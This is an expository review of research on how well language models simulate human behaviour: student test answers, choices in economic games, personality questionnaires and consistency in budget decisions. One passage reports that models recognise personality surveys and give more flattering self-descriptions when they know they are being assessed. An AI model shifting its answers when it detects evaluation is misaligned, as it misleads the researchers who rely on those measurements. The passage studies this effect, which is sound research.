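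This calculation fails if every simulated student answers correctly. The easier the designer assumes the question to be, the more likely a perfect result becomes, so the difficulty estimate has no lower limit. If two questions both have perfect results, the designer can't tell which is harder.

The particular mistakes a simulated student makes also matter. Suppose a real student answers 3 − 2⅕ with 1⅕ instead of ⅘. The student has subtracted the whole numbers and kept the fraction, which suggests a specific misunderstanding that a teacher could correct. A simulation that made random errors would not help a designer find questions that reveal this misunderstanding.

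Asking a model to answer like an average student has not worked reliably. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) compared 11 models with American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. Without special instructions, the strong models outperformed the average student in every grade. Telling a model which grade to imitate lowered some scores, raised others and left some almost unchanged. Srivatsa and colleagues found no combination of model and prompt that worked for both mathematics and reading in all three grades.

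More capable models can be worse at simulating students. Benedetto, Aradelli and colleagues described a "curse of hyperaccuracy" in *Using LLMs to Simulate Students' Responses to Exam Questions* (2024). They asked models to answer science questions as students of different abilities and scored how consistently accuracy rose with the ability in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues cite the scores as 0.86 for GPT-3.5 and 0.74 for GPT-4, although GPT-4 was better at reasoning. If a model answers nearly everything correctly as a weak student, it has little room to improve as a strong one. In mathematics, Senthil Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 was 99.0% accurate whichever person it was supposed to be.

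GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both tuned models, so the comparison is between a weaker chatbot and a stronger one. It doesn't show how either would have answered before tuning.

### Telling a model what a student can't do

Zhou and colleagues tried describing a student's skills in detail. They used a test of 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had taken decades earlier. Previous researchers had divided the test into five skills, such as simplifying fractions or borrowing from a whole number, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles of skills a student has or lacks. In the prompt, they stated whether the student had mastered each skill and described what the student could or couldn't do.

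The prompt asked the model to act as an experienced mathematics teacher and predict the exact answers a student would write, rather than to play the student. The researchers simulated 536 students under each of three conditions. In the first, the teacher was given no profile and predicted the answers of a "typical student". In the second, each student had a random profile. In the third, each profile appeared about as often as it did among the real students. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

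| | No profile | Random profiles | Profiles in realistic proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different patterns of right and wrong answers (real students: 267) | 5 | 133 | 56 |
| Overlap with the real spread of ability (1 = identical) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Rank correlation with the real difficulty of the questions | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Typical error in estimated difficulty | 3.96 | 1.40 | 0.73 |

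Without a profile, 64% of the simulated tests had no mistakes. Profiles made the answers much more varied and the difficulty estimates much better. Realistic proportions of profiles produced fewer answer patterns than random proportions, partly because a third of the simulated students had mastered all five skills and the model gave them very similar answers. The remaining error of 0.73 still matters, because it would put a student's chance of answering a question correctly at about 67% or 33% when it is really 50%.

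The method worked less well for some of the other seven model setups. Even when the profile listed all five skills as mastered, Qwen 3.5 27B's simulated students reached only about the average ability of the real ones. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, DeepSeek V3.2 instead produced students who scored an average of 2.8 points out of 15 higher than their profiles implied.

The results are also probably better than a test designer could expect in practice. Zhou and colleagues estimated the realistic proportions from the same students whose results they were trying to reproduce. The test is public and widely studied, so the models may have seen it in training, although memorization alone would not explain why profiles helped so much. The study also used only one short test, whose problems divide neatly into a few skills.

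Reasoning before answering is one possible cause of hyper-accuracy, and researchers can test its effect by turning it on and off. Without profiles, Gemini 3.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 both overestimated the typical student more with reasoning on. Gemini's estimate was 1.35 standard deviations above the real average with reasoning on and 0.74 above it with reasoning off, while DeepSeek's was 1.40 and 0.43. But reasoning also helped Gemini use the profiles, raising the overlap with real students' abilities from 0.67 to 0.81 when the profiles were random. Both models are tuned whether reasoning is on or off, so these comparisons can't show the effect of post-training as a whole.

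Other researchers have tried to simulate a whole class. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, assigned simulated students to four achievement levels, from "below basic" to "advanced". A class of 300 included 75 students at the lowest level and 45 at the highest. Zhou and colleagues report that this method reproduced the difficulty order of questions from a national mathematics test, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82.

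Acquaye and colleagues also found that models that did poorly on the questions themselves tended to simulate students better. Llama 3.3 70B, which answered 92% correctly, simulated students relatively poorly. This fits the curse of hyperaccuracy, but the effect is hard to attribute to tuning. A weak model may resemble a struggling student only because it can't solve the problems either. None of these studies compared a base model with its tuned version on the same questions to separate the effects of ability and tuning.

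Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues report in *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning* that putting examples in the prompt brought simulated responses closer to those of real students than role-playing instructions alone did.

*From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports weaker results from prompting. It describes attempts to simulate students of different abilities on SAT algebra questions, using three language models and seven comparison methods. Whatever the student's profile, the scores stayed within 14 percentage points of the maximum. It's unclear why profiles helped so much more with fractions, but it may be easy to work out which fraction problems a student without a given skill will miss.

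They use a knowledge graph, a separate map of what the student knows, instead of the language model to determine whether each answer is right or wrong. The result is a weighted random draw, so accuracy follows the student's profile. They also recommend checking which questions the simulated students get wrong, because another method produced about the right number of errors but on the wrong questions. Using a knowledge graph avoids relying on a capable model to answer below its ability, but the designer has to specify what the student doesn't know.

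## Generosity, fairness and trust in economic games

Economic games are a good test of whether chatbots choose as a kind and fair person would, because there is no correct answer to how much money a person should share that a chatbot could recall. In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play six such games and answer a personality questionnaire, and compared the results with data from more than 100,000 people. They asked ChatGPT what it would do itself, so unlike a digital twin, it wasn't imitating anyone. ChatGPT was usually more generous and cooperative than the average person.

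### Six games

The researchers tested two tuned models from March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model played each role in 30 separate sessions, or more in a few games. The human data came from MobLab, a platform teachers use to run economics experiments in class. It covered 88,595 players from 2015 to 2023, mostly college and high school students. Another 19,719 people had taken the personality questionnaire online. A preprint of the study, *A Turing Test* (2023), has a supplement with detailed results for each game.

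The rules are simple:

- **Dictator game:** One player divides $100 with another, who has no say.
- **Ultimatum game:** A proposer offers a responder part of $100, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Here the responder names the smallest offer they would accept.
- **Trust game:** An investor with $100 decides how much to hand to a banker. The experimenter triples that amount, and the banker decides how much of it to return.
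- **Public goods game:** Four players each have $20 and decide how much to put into a shared pot. Every player then receives half of the total in the pot. A dollar in the pot brings the group $2 but returns only 50 cents to the player who contributed it.
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $700 and the other gets nothing. The game lasts five rounds.
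- **Bomb risk game:** A player decides how many of 100 boxes to open and earns a reward for each one. One box hides a bomb, and opening it wipes out all the earnings.

The table shows how people and the two models played. The averages for the trust and public goods games are calculated from the payoffs in the supplement.

| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator: average gift | $26 | $35 | $50 |
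| Ultimatum: most common offer | $50 | $40 | $50 |
| Ultimatum: most common minimum demand | about $50 | $30 | $1 |
| Trust: average investment | $44 | $36 | $46 |
| Trust: average return on a $50 investment | $59 | $113 | $89 |
| Public goods: average contribution | $9.0 | $11.2 | $10.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperation in the first round | 45.1% | 76.7% | 91.7% |
| Bomb risk: most common number of boxes | 50 | 50 | 50 |

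The differences are large in the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma, the banker's role in the trust game and the minimum demands of ultimatum responders, and smaller elsewhere. GPT-4 invested only slightly more than people in the trust game. The paper says both models invested more, but its payoff figures imply that GPT-3.5 invested less. GPT-4 was not always more generous than GPT-3.5, which returned more as a banker and contributed more to the shared pot.

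GPT-4 split the $100 evenly in every session of the dictator game, often using words such as "fair" and "equal". The average MobLab player gave about half as much. GPT-4's choice matches what people tend to approve of. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people how appropriate different gifts were in a dictator game. They rated giving nothing very poorly, and ratings were highest for a gift of 5, presumably half of the money. The highest-rated gift was the same whether a person or a chatbot made the decision.

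GPT-3.5 also moved toward the even split when the researchers asked it to explain its choice. Its average gift rose from $35 to $46, and its most common gift rose from $30 to $50. With a game host present, the average was $42, though this smaller change could more easily be due to chance. GPT-4 already gave half every time, so it could not move any closer to an even split.

In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns $300 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Against a randomly chosen person, GPT-4 would earn an average of $205 in that round, compared with $345 for a human player. Its partner would earn an average of $531, compared with $345 when playing a human.

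GPT-4 didn't cooperate unconditionally, however. When the other player defected in the first round, every GPT-4 session that had cooperated switched to defecting. Most returned to cooperating in the third round, even though the other player had defected again. In that round, 25 of 30 GPT-4 sessions cooperated, compared with 14 of 30 for GPT-3.5. Many people would call it fair but forgiving to punish briefly and then try cooperating again.

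### A test that rewards typical answers

The "Turing test" in the paper's title is a calculation, and nobody talked to the chatbot to judge whether it was human. For each role, a computer drew one of the chatbot's choices and one person's choice at random, then checked which was more common among people. The chatbot won if its choice was more common, lost if the person's was, and tied if they were equally common. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times.

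Averaged over all the games, two people drawn at random each won 39.5% of their comparisons and tied the rest. GPT-4 passed because it won more often than it lost (45.2% to 31.3%), while GPT-3.5 failed, with 30.0% wins and 45.3% losses.

GPT-4 could do better than an actual person because the test rewards typical answers. As proposer in the ultimatum game, it always offered $50, the most common human offer. It therefore tied with the roughly 34% of people who made the same offer, beat the other 66%, and could never lose. Real people sometimes lose because some of them make unusual choices.

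A model can therefore pass the test without reproducing any human variety, as Mei and colleagues note in a footnote. If the judge also knew how the chatbot usually plays, a chatbot that always gave the most common human answer would lose every time, because that answer would be more typical of the chatbot than of people.

The dictator game shows that the test is also a poor measure of average generosity. GPT-4 gave almost twice as much as people did on average, yet it won 45.6% of draws and lost 33.9%, because many people split evenly and its answer was therefore a common one. GPT-3.5's average gift was much closer to the human average, but it lost 75.4% of draws because relatively few people give amounts such as $30. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 lost 50.3% of draws and won only 3.8% because it cooperated, while defecting is more common among people.

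### How much weight on the other player?

The researchers also asked what goal would best explain the models' choices. They assumed that a player tries to maximize

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

where b is a number between 0 and 1. A completely selfish player has b = 1, a completely selfless one has b = 0, and a player with b = 0.5 cares equally about both payoffs.

To estimate b, they tried different values and worked out the best possible score for each against typical human partners. They then measured how far the player's actual choices fell short of that score. If the best possible score is 50 and a choice scores 40, the shortfall is 20%, or 0.2, and the error is its square, 0.04. The best-fitting value of b, the one with the lowest average error, was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people.

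In the prisoner's dilemma, a small difference in b, the weight a player puts on their own payoff, can change whether they cooperate. Cooperating costs a player $300 and gives the partner an extra $400, whatever the partner does. It is therefore worthwhile when 400 × (1 − b) exceeds 300 × b, or when b is below 4/7, about 0.57. A player with b = 0.5 cooperates and a player with b = 0.6 defects.

But b = 0.5 can't explain why GPT-4 splits the money evenly in the dictator game. The two payoffs always add up to $100, so with b = 0.5 every split scores 0.5 × 100 = 50, and the player has no reason to prefer one over another. The best choice is to keep everything if b is above 0.5 and to give everything away if it is below, so no value of b makes an even split the single best choice.

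Mei and colleagues also tried a version with square roots:

(b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²

The square root makes each additional dollar count for less, so a dollar is worth more to the player who has less. With b = 0.5, an even split scores (0.5 × √50 + 0.5 × √50)² = 50. Keeping everything scores (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0)² = 5² = 25. The table compares the two versions.

| Own payoff / partner's payoff | Simple version, b = 0.5 | Square-root version, b = 0.5 | Simple version, b = 0.6 | Square-root version, b = 0.6 |
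|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 / $0 | 50 | 25 | 60 | 36 |
| $70 / $30 | 50 | 47.9 | 54 | 52.0 |
| $50 / $50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| $30 / $70 | 50 | 47.9 | 46 | 44.0 |

In the square-root version, the best choice is an even split when b = 0.5 and keeping about $69 when b = 0.6, close to the $74 people kept on average. A separate statistical estimate for the dictator game, also using square roots, gave b = 0.50 for GPT-4, 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.66 for people. These figures capture the difference in generosity better than the simple version does.

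The flat scores in the second column also weaken the main result. When b is 0.5, every choice in the dictator game is equally good, so every player fits perfectly, including one who keeps all the money. The same is true of the banker, who divides a fixed sum, and of the public goods game, where a contributed dollar costs the giver 50 cents and brings each other player 50 cents. These are three of the seven roles in the fit, so b = 0.5 has an advantage whoever is playing. The average errors at b = 0.5 and b = 0.6 are also close, at 0.05 and 0.04 for people, while GPT-4's rounds to 0.03 at both. The fit supports the idea that the chatbots acted less selfishly than people, but the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 is not a precise measure of how much less.

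### Answers that a saint might not give

GPT-4's even offers in the ultimatum game look generous, but they also paid well. About 92% of people would accept $50, so GPT-4 would earn an average of $46 as proposer, compared with $34 for human proposers. A selfish player who understood people would make similar offers, and purely selfish preferences (b = 1) fit both chatbots and people best in this game. Investing in the trust game can also be selfish, because people returned an average of $59 on a $50 investment.

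As responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as $1. Fewer than a fifth of people would accept so little. The choice maximizes the responder's payoff, and GPT-4's explanations followed that reasoning, with words such as "nothing", "better than" and "something". GPT-4 chose $1 even more often when told to act as a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator.

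A very forgiving person might also accept $1, because rejecting the offer would leave both players with nothing. An answer of $1 therefore doesn't clearly separate the kind ideal from the payoff-maximizing one. But neither ideal explains GPT-4's second most common demand, $50, because under the formula, accepting any positive offer is best for every value of b. GPT-4 seems to have switched between two familiar answers, one from economics textbooks and one from common ideas of fairness.

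In the bomb risk game, both models usually opened 50 boxes, which gives the highest average reward, 25 points. People also chose 50 most often, but their choices varied more, and one group opened a single box. GPT-4 wasn't consistently rational, since in about 14% of sessions it opened 99 boxes, which leaves a 1% chance of avoiding the bomb and an average reward of less than one point.

Results also depended on the version of ChatGPT. The paid web version mostly behaved like GPT-4, including in the dictator game. But as an investor in the trust game, it handed over only $20 on average, much less than GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or people.

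### Personality questionnaires

GPT-4 shared its money evenly every time, but it described itself as less agreeable than most people. On a questionnaire about the "Big Five" personality traits, it scored higher than only 32.4% of people on agreeableness, which covers being warm, modest and cooperative. GPT-3.5 scored higher than only 17.2%. If GPT-4 were simply a kinder than average character, its description of itself should have reflected that.

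The way researchers ask the questions strongly affects the answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several tuned models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new chat for each batch. The more questions a batch contained, the more flattering the models' answers became. The table compares GPT-4's results with its earlier scores from Mei and colleagues, who used a shorter questionnaire and an earlier version of the model.

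| Trait | Share of people GPT-4 outscored (Mei and colleagues) | Score from 1 to 5, one question per chat (Salecha and colleagues) | Score from 1 to 5, twenty questions per chat (Salecha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 32.4% | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Conscientiousness | 62.7% | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 53.4% | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Openness | 37.9% | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Neuroticism | 41.3% | 2.87 | 2.02 |

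People generally regard the first four traits as desirable and neuroticism as undesirable, so all five scores moved in the direction people prefer. The average change was very large, at 1.2 times the standard deviation of people's scores.

Salecha and colleagues think language models answer differently when they can tell someone is assessing their personality. After seeing five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could recognize that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey changed its answers about as much as asking five questions at once, even when it saw only one question. The effect remained when the researchers reworded or reordered the questions. About half of it remained when they used only negatively worded questions, so a tendency to agree with everything can't fully explain it.

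Salecha and colleagues warn that this bias may have influenced the personality results from Mei and colleagues. But Mei and colleagues asked each question in a new chat, where the bias was smallest. Asking the questions in batches would probably have raised GPT-4's agreeableness score, perhaps above the human median. When GPT-4 was asked one question at a time, its scores on all five traits were fairly close to 3, the neutral answer, so its low ranking may be partly because it avoids claiming to have a personality.

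People also give flattering answers on personality questionnaires, so a model that does the same may have learned this by imitating people rather than from human raters. The bias was larger in newer models. Going from one question to ten shifted Llama 3's answers by about one human standard deviation, compared with 0.18 for Llama 2, and GPT-4's by 1.06, compared with 0.48 for GPT-3.5. Newer models differ in size and training text as well as in post-training, and the researchers tested no base models.

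### Objections to the comparison

Mei and colleagues couldn't pay a chatbot, so they asked what it would do with imaginary money. Giving away $50 that doesn't exist is easy, so it is hard to call GPT-4 altruistic in the way that a person who gives up real money is. But simulated participants never receive real money, so researchers who want to use chatbots in place of people still need to know that the chatbots' choices will be too generous.

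Most of the human players were students, who may share less than other adults, but a comparison with other experiments suggests that this wasn't a serious problem. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses averages from reviews of many human experiments. People in those experiments gave away 28% of the money in the dictator game, compared with 26% on MobLab, so GPT-4's 50% is well above both. In the trust game, however, investors handed over 50% on average, so GPT-4's 46% isn't unusually high.

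A more basic problem is comparing repeated runs of one model with thousands of people. Each model's choices varied less than people's did, but one person's choices might also vary less if they played the same game 30 times. About a fifth of people split the money evenly in the dictator game, and it wouldn't be strange for one of them to do so every time. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a later set of slides, *AI Behavioral Science*, they describe the default chatbot as "just one subject".

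GPT-4's narrow range of answers therefore makes it a poor substitute for a population, though the same range wouldn't be unusual in one person. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), Mei said that the model's generosity could be useful in negotiation or caregiving, but that its narrow preferences were a limitation in product design, policymaking and education.

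The wording of a game can also affect the result. Bin Tareaf had twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Swapping the order of the two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Mei and colleagues varied the context of some games, but GPT-4's 91.7% came from a single set of instructions, and another wording might have given a different figure.

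The study included no base model, so it can't show whether post-training made GPT-4 more generous. The researchers found no evidence that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to play these games in any particular way, but rewards for polite and considerate answers could still have had that effect. A base model might also split the money evenly, because text about sharing often presents an equal split as fair. Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 can't settle the question, since both are tuned and they differ in many other ways.

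The default prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which came before the instructions in every game, may also be a cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 still split the money evenly in the dictator game when the researchers replaced the default prompt with descriptions of seven occupations, including investment fund manager and game theorist.

### Chatbots from other companies

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) later tested whether the results of their original study were peculiar to ChatGPT. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, they gave the same games to chatbots from five companies and collected 50 answers for each. The table shows the results for each company's leading model. The wins and losses are from the statistical "Turing test", averaged over all the games.

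| Player | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 46.4% | 24.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 100% | 41.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 40.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 36.3% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60% | 29.9% | 52.9% |

All five models cooperated more than people did, and most split the money evenly in the dictator game. The simple payoff formula again fitted best at b = 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.6 for people. Xie and colleagues write that all the chatbots showed a remarkable ability to pass the test, but Claude and Gemini lost more often than they won.

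Too much generosity can make a model less typical, as it did with Gemini. As proposer in the ultimatum game, Gemini often offered the other player between $90 and $99. Neither fairness nor self-interest requires such an offer, and most people seem unlikely to endorse it. The models also differed in how much risk they took. In the bomb risk game, Llama and Mistral usually opened 50 boxes, while GPT-4o opened 14 on average.

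Xie and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' answers were, using the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the average distance that one set of answers would have to move to match another. GPT-4o, Llama, Claude and Mistral were 4 to 13 points from one another but 20 to 24 points from people. This makes the "just one subject" objection less reassuring. Although one person who always gives half is unremarkable, chatbots from several companies all do so, and a researcher therefore can't restore human variety by using several of them. Of the versions tested, an old GPT-3.5 model came closest to people, probably because its answers were more varied. Later versions of GPT-4 generally gave more concentrated answers than earlier ones.

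*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with MobLab players and people who had taken personality questionnaires. In the dictator game, all nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were exactly the same distance from the human answers, 25.8 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The nine models therefore very likely gave the same answers. The distance is also about what a constant even split would produce, since people give about $26 on average and seldom more than half. Three years after GPT-4, the leading chatbots still seem to share the money equally almost every time.

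Results varied more between models in the prisoner's dilemma. Three Claude models had a distance of 57 points, the largest possible, so they always made the choice that fewer people make, presumably to cooperate. GPT-5.4 and two versions of GPT-5.6, all reasoning models, had distances of 42 or 43 points. Almost constant defection would produce these distances, but cooperating about 85% of the time would produce similar ones.

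Huang and colleagues also compared the spread of answers across nine tasks, including the games and questionnaires. For the general-purpose models they examined most closely, the standard deviation was between 53% and 70% of the human figure. Yet most general-purpose models were more accurate when they wrote out the distribution of people's answers than when they answered one at a time.

A chatbot can make more varied choices when researchers add different character descriptions to its instructions, as Mei and colleagues describe in *AI Behavioral Science*. A model told that it is "naturally generous" gives away about 70% of the money, while one told to put its own benefit first gives about 30%. The researchers could then look for a mixture of descriptions that matched the spread of human choices. The model can evidently play a less generous person, but researchers need to know how common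 such people are to decide how often to ask for one.

Further training on human choices is another way to restore variety. Huang and colleagues trained two tuned models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on almost 650,000 examples from games, questionnaires and research papers, and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. The models became 46% to 63% better at matching the overall distribution of answers, but only 4% to 12% better at predicting what a particular person would do.

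## Consistency in budget choices

Economists study preferences such as generosity, but they also ask whether someone's choices are consistent with one another, whatever the preferences behind them. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 10,000 budget decisions. Its choices were more consistent than people's, but became much less consistent when the researchers reworded the prices.

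### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose a buyer has $100 to spend on two goods. When the first costs $1 and the second $2, the buyer takes 20 units of the first and 40 of the second, spending 20 × 1 + 40 × 2 = $100. When the prices are swapped, the buyer takes 40 units of the first and 20 of the second, which again costs $100.

At the first prices, the bundle of 40 and 20 would have cost 40 × 1 + 20 × 2 = $80. The buyer could afford it but chose 20 and 40, which reveals a preference for 20 and 40. At the second prices, the bundle of 20 and 40 would also have cost $80, but the buyer chose 40 and 20, which reveals the opposite preference. No stable preference explains both choices if the buyer prefers more of the goods to less.

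This method is called *revealed preference*. Its main test also covers longer chains, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) attributes the test's usefulness to Afriat's theorem, under which a set of choices passes if and only if some *utility function*, a score for every possible bundle, gives each chosen bundle the highest score among those affordable. If the choices pass, no other test of the same data can show that the chooser wasn't maximizing a utility function.

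Most people contradict themselves at least slightly, so researchers measure how serious the contradictions are with the *critical cost efficiency index*. They count a rejected bundle as affordable only if it would have cost no more than a fraction *e* of the budget, and the index is the highest value *e* can reach before a contradiction appears. In the example, both rejected bundles would have cost 80% of the budget, so the index is 0.8, which means roughly that the buyer wastes up to 20% of the money. If the bundles had cost 80% and 95% of the budget, the index would be 0.95, because the contradiction disappears once either bundle no longer counts as affordable. Over many choices, the index depends only on the worst contradiction.

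A person who always keeps all the money and one who always shares it equally with a stranger can both score a perfect 1, as can a cautious investor and a bold one. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that someone is selfish or correct. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* describes worms that choose food as if maximizing utility, and notes that passing the consistency test doesn't require or prove reasoning.

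### Assets, delays, strangers and tomatoes

In each of Chen and colleagues' tasks, GPT divided 100 points between two options with different returns. For example, each point might bring $0.80 from one option and $0.20 from the other. There were four kinds of decision:

- **Risk:** two assets, only one of which would pay out, with a 50% chance for each.
- **Time:** a payment today and a payment in one month.
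- **Social:** money for the player and money for a randomly matched stranger.
- **Food:** meat and tomatoes.

The researchers had GPT make 25 decisions of one kind, with randomly drawn returns, and gave the set one consistency score. They repeated this 100 times for each kind of decision. They told GPT to act as "a human decision maker" but also to choose what it liked most, which mixes role-playing with asking for the model's own choice.

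They gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample. Each person saw one of three versions: the original, one with reworded prices, or one with a list of 11 options. The table gives the average scores.

| Decision | People, original version | GPT, original version | GPT, reworded prices | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
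| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, between 81 and 95 of every 100 GPT runs contained no contradiction. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random contradicted themselves. GPT was also more consistent than people on three other measures.

The human scores are high too, so the difference is small. People's worst contradictions cost them about 2% to 4% of the budget on average, compared with less than half a percent for GPT. Some of these contradictions may have been slips, because each person made 100 decisions and half the participants finished the study in about 30 minutes.

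GPT's consistency scores barely changed when the researchers told it to act as a young child or as someone with an elementary school education, whereas real people's consistency varied with such characteristics. Chen and colleagues see this as a reassuring sign of fairness, but they also compare it to the hyper-accuracy distortion. A simulated child who budgets as consistently as a college graduate resembles Alice, a five-year-old simulated by GPT-4, who calculated how long it would take to drive to the moon.

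### One rule for four kinds of choice

Chen and colleagues also estimated the preferences that best explained the choices. In a simplified form, they assumed that a chooser maximizes

a × x^ρ + (1 − a) × y^ρ

where x and y are the amounts received from the two options. The weight *a* is the importance of the first option. The exponent ρ describes how strongly the chooser favors whichever option has the better return. If ρ is close to 1, almost all the points go to that option, and if ρ is close to 0, each option gets a fixed share of the points.

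| Decision | What *a* measures | a, people | a, GPT | ρ, people | ρ, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Weight on the better outcome | 0.618 | 0.508 | 0.335 | 0.488 |
| Time | Weight on today's payment | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.981 | 0.466 |
| Social | Weight on one's own payment | 0.735 | 0.512 | 0.330 | 0.520 |
| Food | Weight on meat | 0.583 | 0.501 | 0.386 | 0.491 |

GPT's estimates are close to 0.5 in every row. Suppose both numbers are exactly 0.5, and the options return M and N per point and receive m and n points. The score is then 0.5 × √(Mm) + 0.5 × √(Nn). It is highest when moving a small number of points from one option to the other brings no gain, which requires M ÷ m = N ÷ n. The points should therefore be in the same proportion as the returns, such as 80 and 20 points for returns of $0.80 and $0.20.

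GPT's sample answers to the comprehension questions are close to this rule. With returns of 0.8 and 0.2, it gave 80 points to itself rather than the stranger, 75 to today's payment and 70 to meat. It gave different reasons each time. It gave itself 80 points to "maximize my return", although that would have taken 100 points, and it favored meat partly for its nutritional value.

So GPT may have had one habit for dividing points instead of four sets of preferences, and such a habit is enough for a nearly perfect score. When both returns are equal, the estimates imply that GPT gives the stranger nearly half the points, while people give about 18 out of 100. GPT would divide its points between meat and tomatoes in almost the same way, so its generosity to the stranger may not reflect fairness.

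GPT's more consistent choices didn't always earn more money. In the time decisions, the estimate for people implies they put nearly everything on the date with the higher return. With returns of $0.80 and $0.20, that earns about $80, while GPT's rule earns 80 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.20 = $68. People were closer than GPT to the payoff-maximizing ideal here, though spreading payments over time isn't a mistake.

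### The same budgets in different words

The original version gave GPT the return on each point, such as "1 point returns 0.8 dollars". The reworded version gave the number of points needed to get a dollar, such as "1.25 points return 1 dollar". Both versions offered the same possible outcomes, so a chooser with stable preferences would have picked the same outcomes in each.

The rewording lowered GPT's scores for all four kinds of decision, most sharply for the social ones, where 88% of runs scored below 0.9. GPT also responded much less to prices. In the original version, the correlation between the relative price of a good and the relative amount GPT bought was between −0.95 and −0.99, so it almost always bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. After the rewording, the correlations ranged from −0.50 for food to +0.27 for the social decisions. The rewording also made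 people less consistent in the risk and time decisions, but it affected GPT more.

GPT calculated the payoffs correctly under the new wording when asked. But the decision prompts required only the two numbers of points, so GPT may have chosen without doing the conversion.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT falls back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the wording is unfamiliar. This can't be the whole explanation, because always spending half the points on each option is perfectly consistent (it maximizes the product of the two amounts). To score as low as it did, GPT must have changed its approach from one decision to the next.

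The list of 11 options also lowered GPT's scores. The list itself could explain part of the drop, since a consistent buyer may contradict themselves slightly if their preferred division of the budget isn't on it. But people faced the same limitation, and their scores fell less. GPT-3.5 was therefore nearly perfectly consistent only when the choices were presented in one way, so its consistency is weak evidence that it had stable preferences about money or food.

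### Newer models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social decisions with four newer tuned models. In the standard version, the model made one decision at a time and could see its earlier answers. In the second, it made all 25 decisions in a single reply, and in the third, it chose from lists of 21 options. They ran each version 100 times per model.

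| Decision and version | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, one at a time | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| Risk, single reply | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.739 |
| Risk, 21 options | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.902 |
| Social, one at a time | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Social, single reply | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| Social, 21 options | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.916 |

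The two larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every version, so the list of options didn't cause them the trouble it had caused GPT-3.5. It still caused trouble for the two small models, and Llama was less consistent than people in the ordinary risk decisions. Post-training alone evidently doesn't make a model more consistent than people. Rewording the prices, which had affected GPT-3.5's social decisions most, was not among the three main changes that Wang and colleagues tested.

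The third change was to assign the models a gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. None of these descriptions significantly changed any model's consistency. In a separate set of games about sharing and risk, the same kinds of description changed the models' choices in 36% of comparisons. A persona prompt can therefore change a model's choices without making them less consistent, which is a problem for researchers who also want to simulate people's inconsistencies.

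*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports very different results for o1-mini, a reasoning model, which scored 0.127 when told to act as a biotechnology expert and 0.298 as an economist. These figures are hard to trust because the same table lists a score of 0.873 for the original GPT, whereas Chen and colleagues reported averages of at least 0.997.

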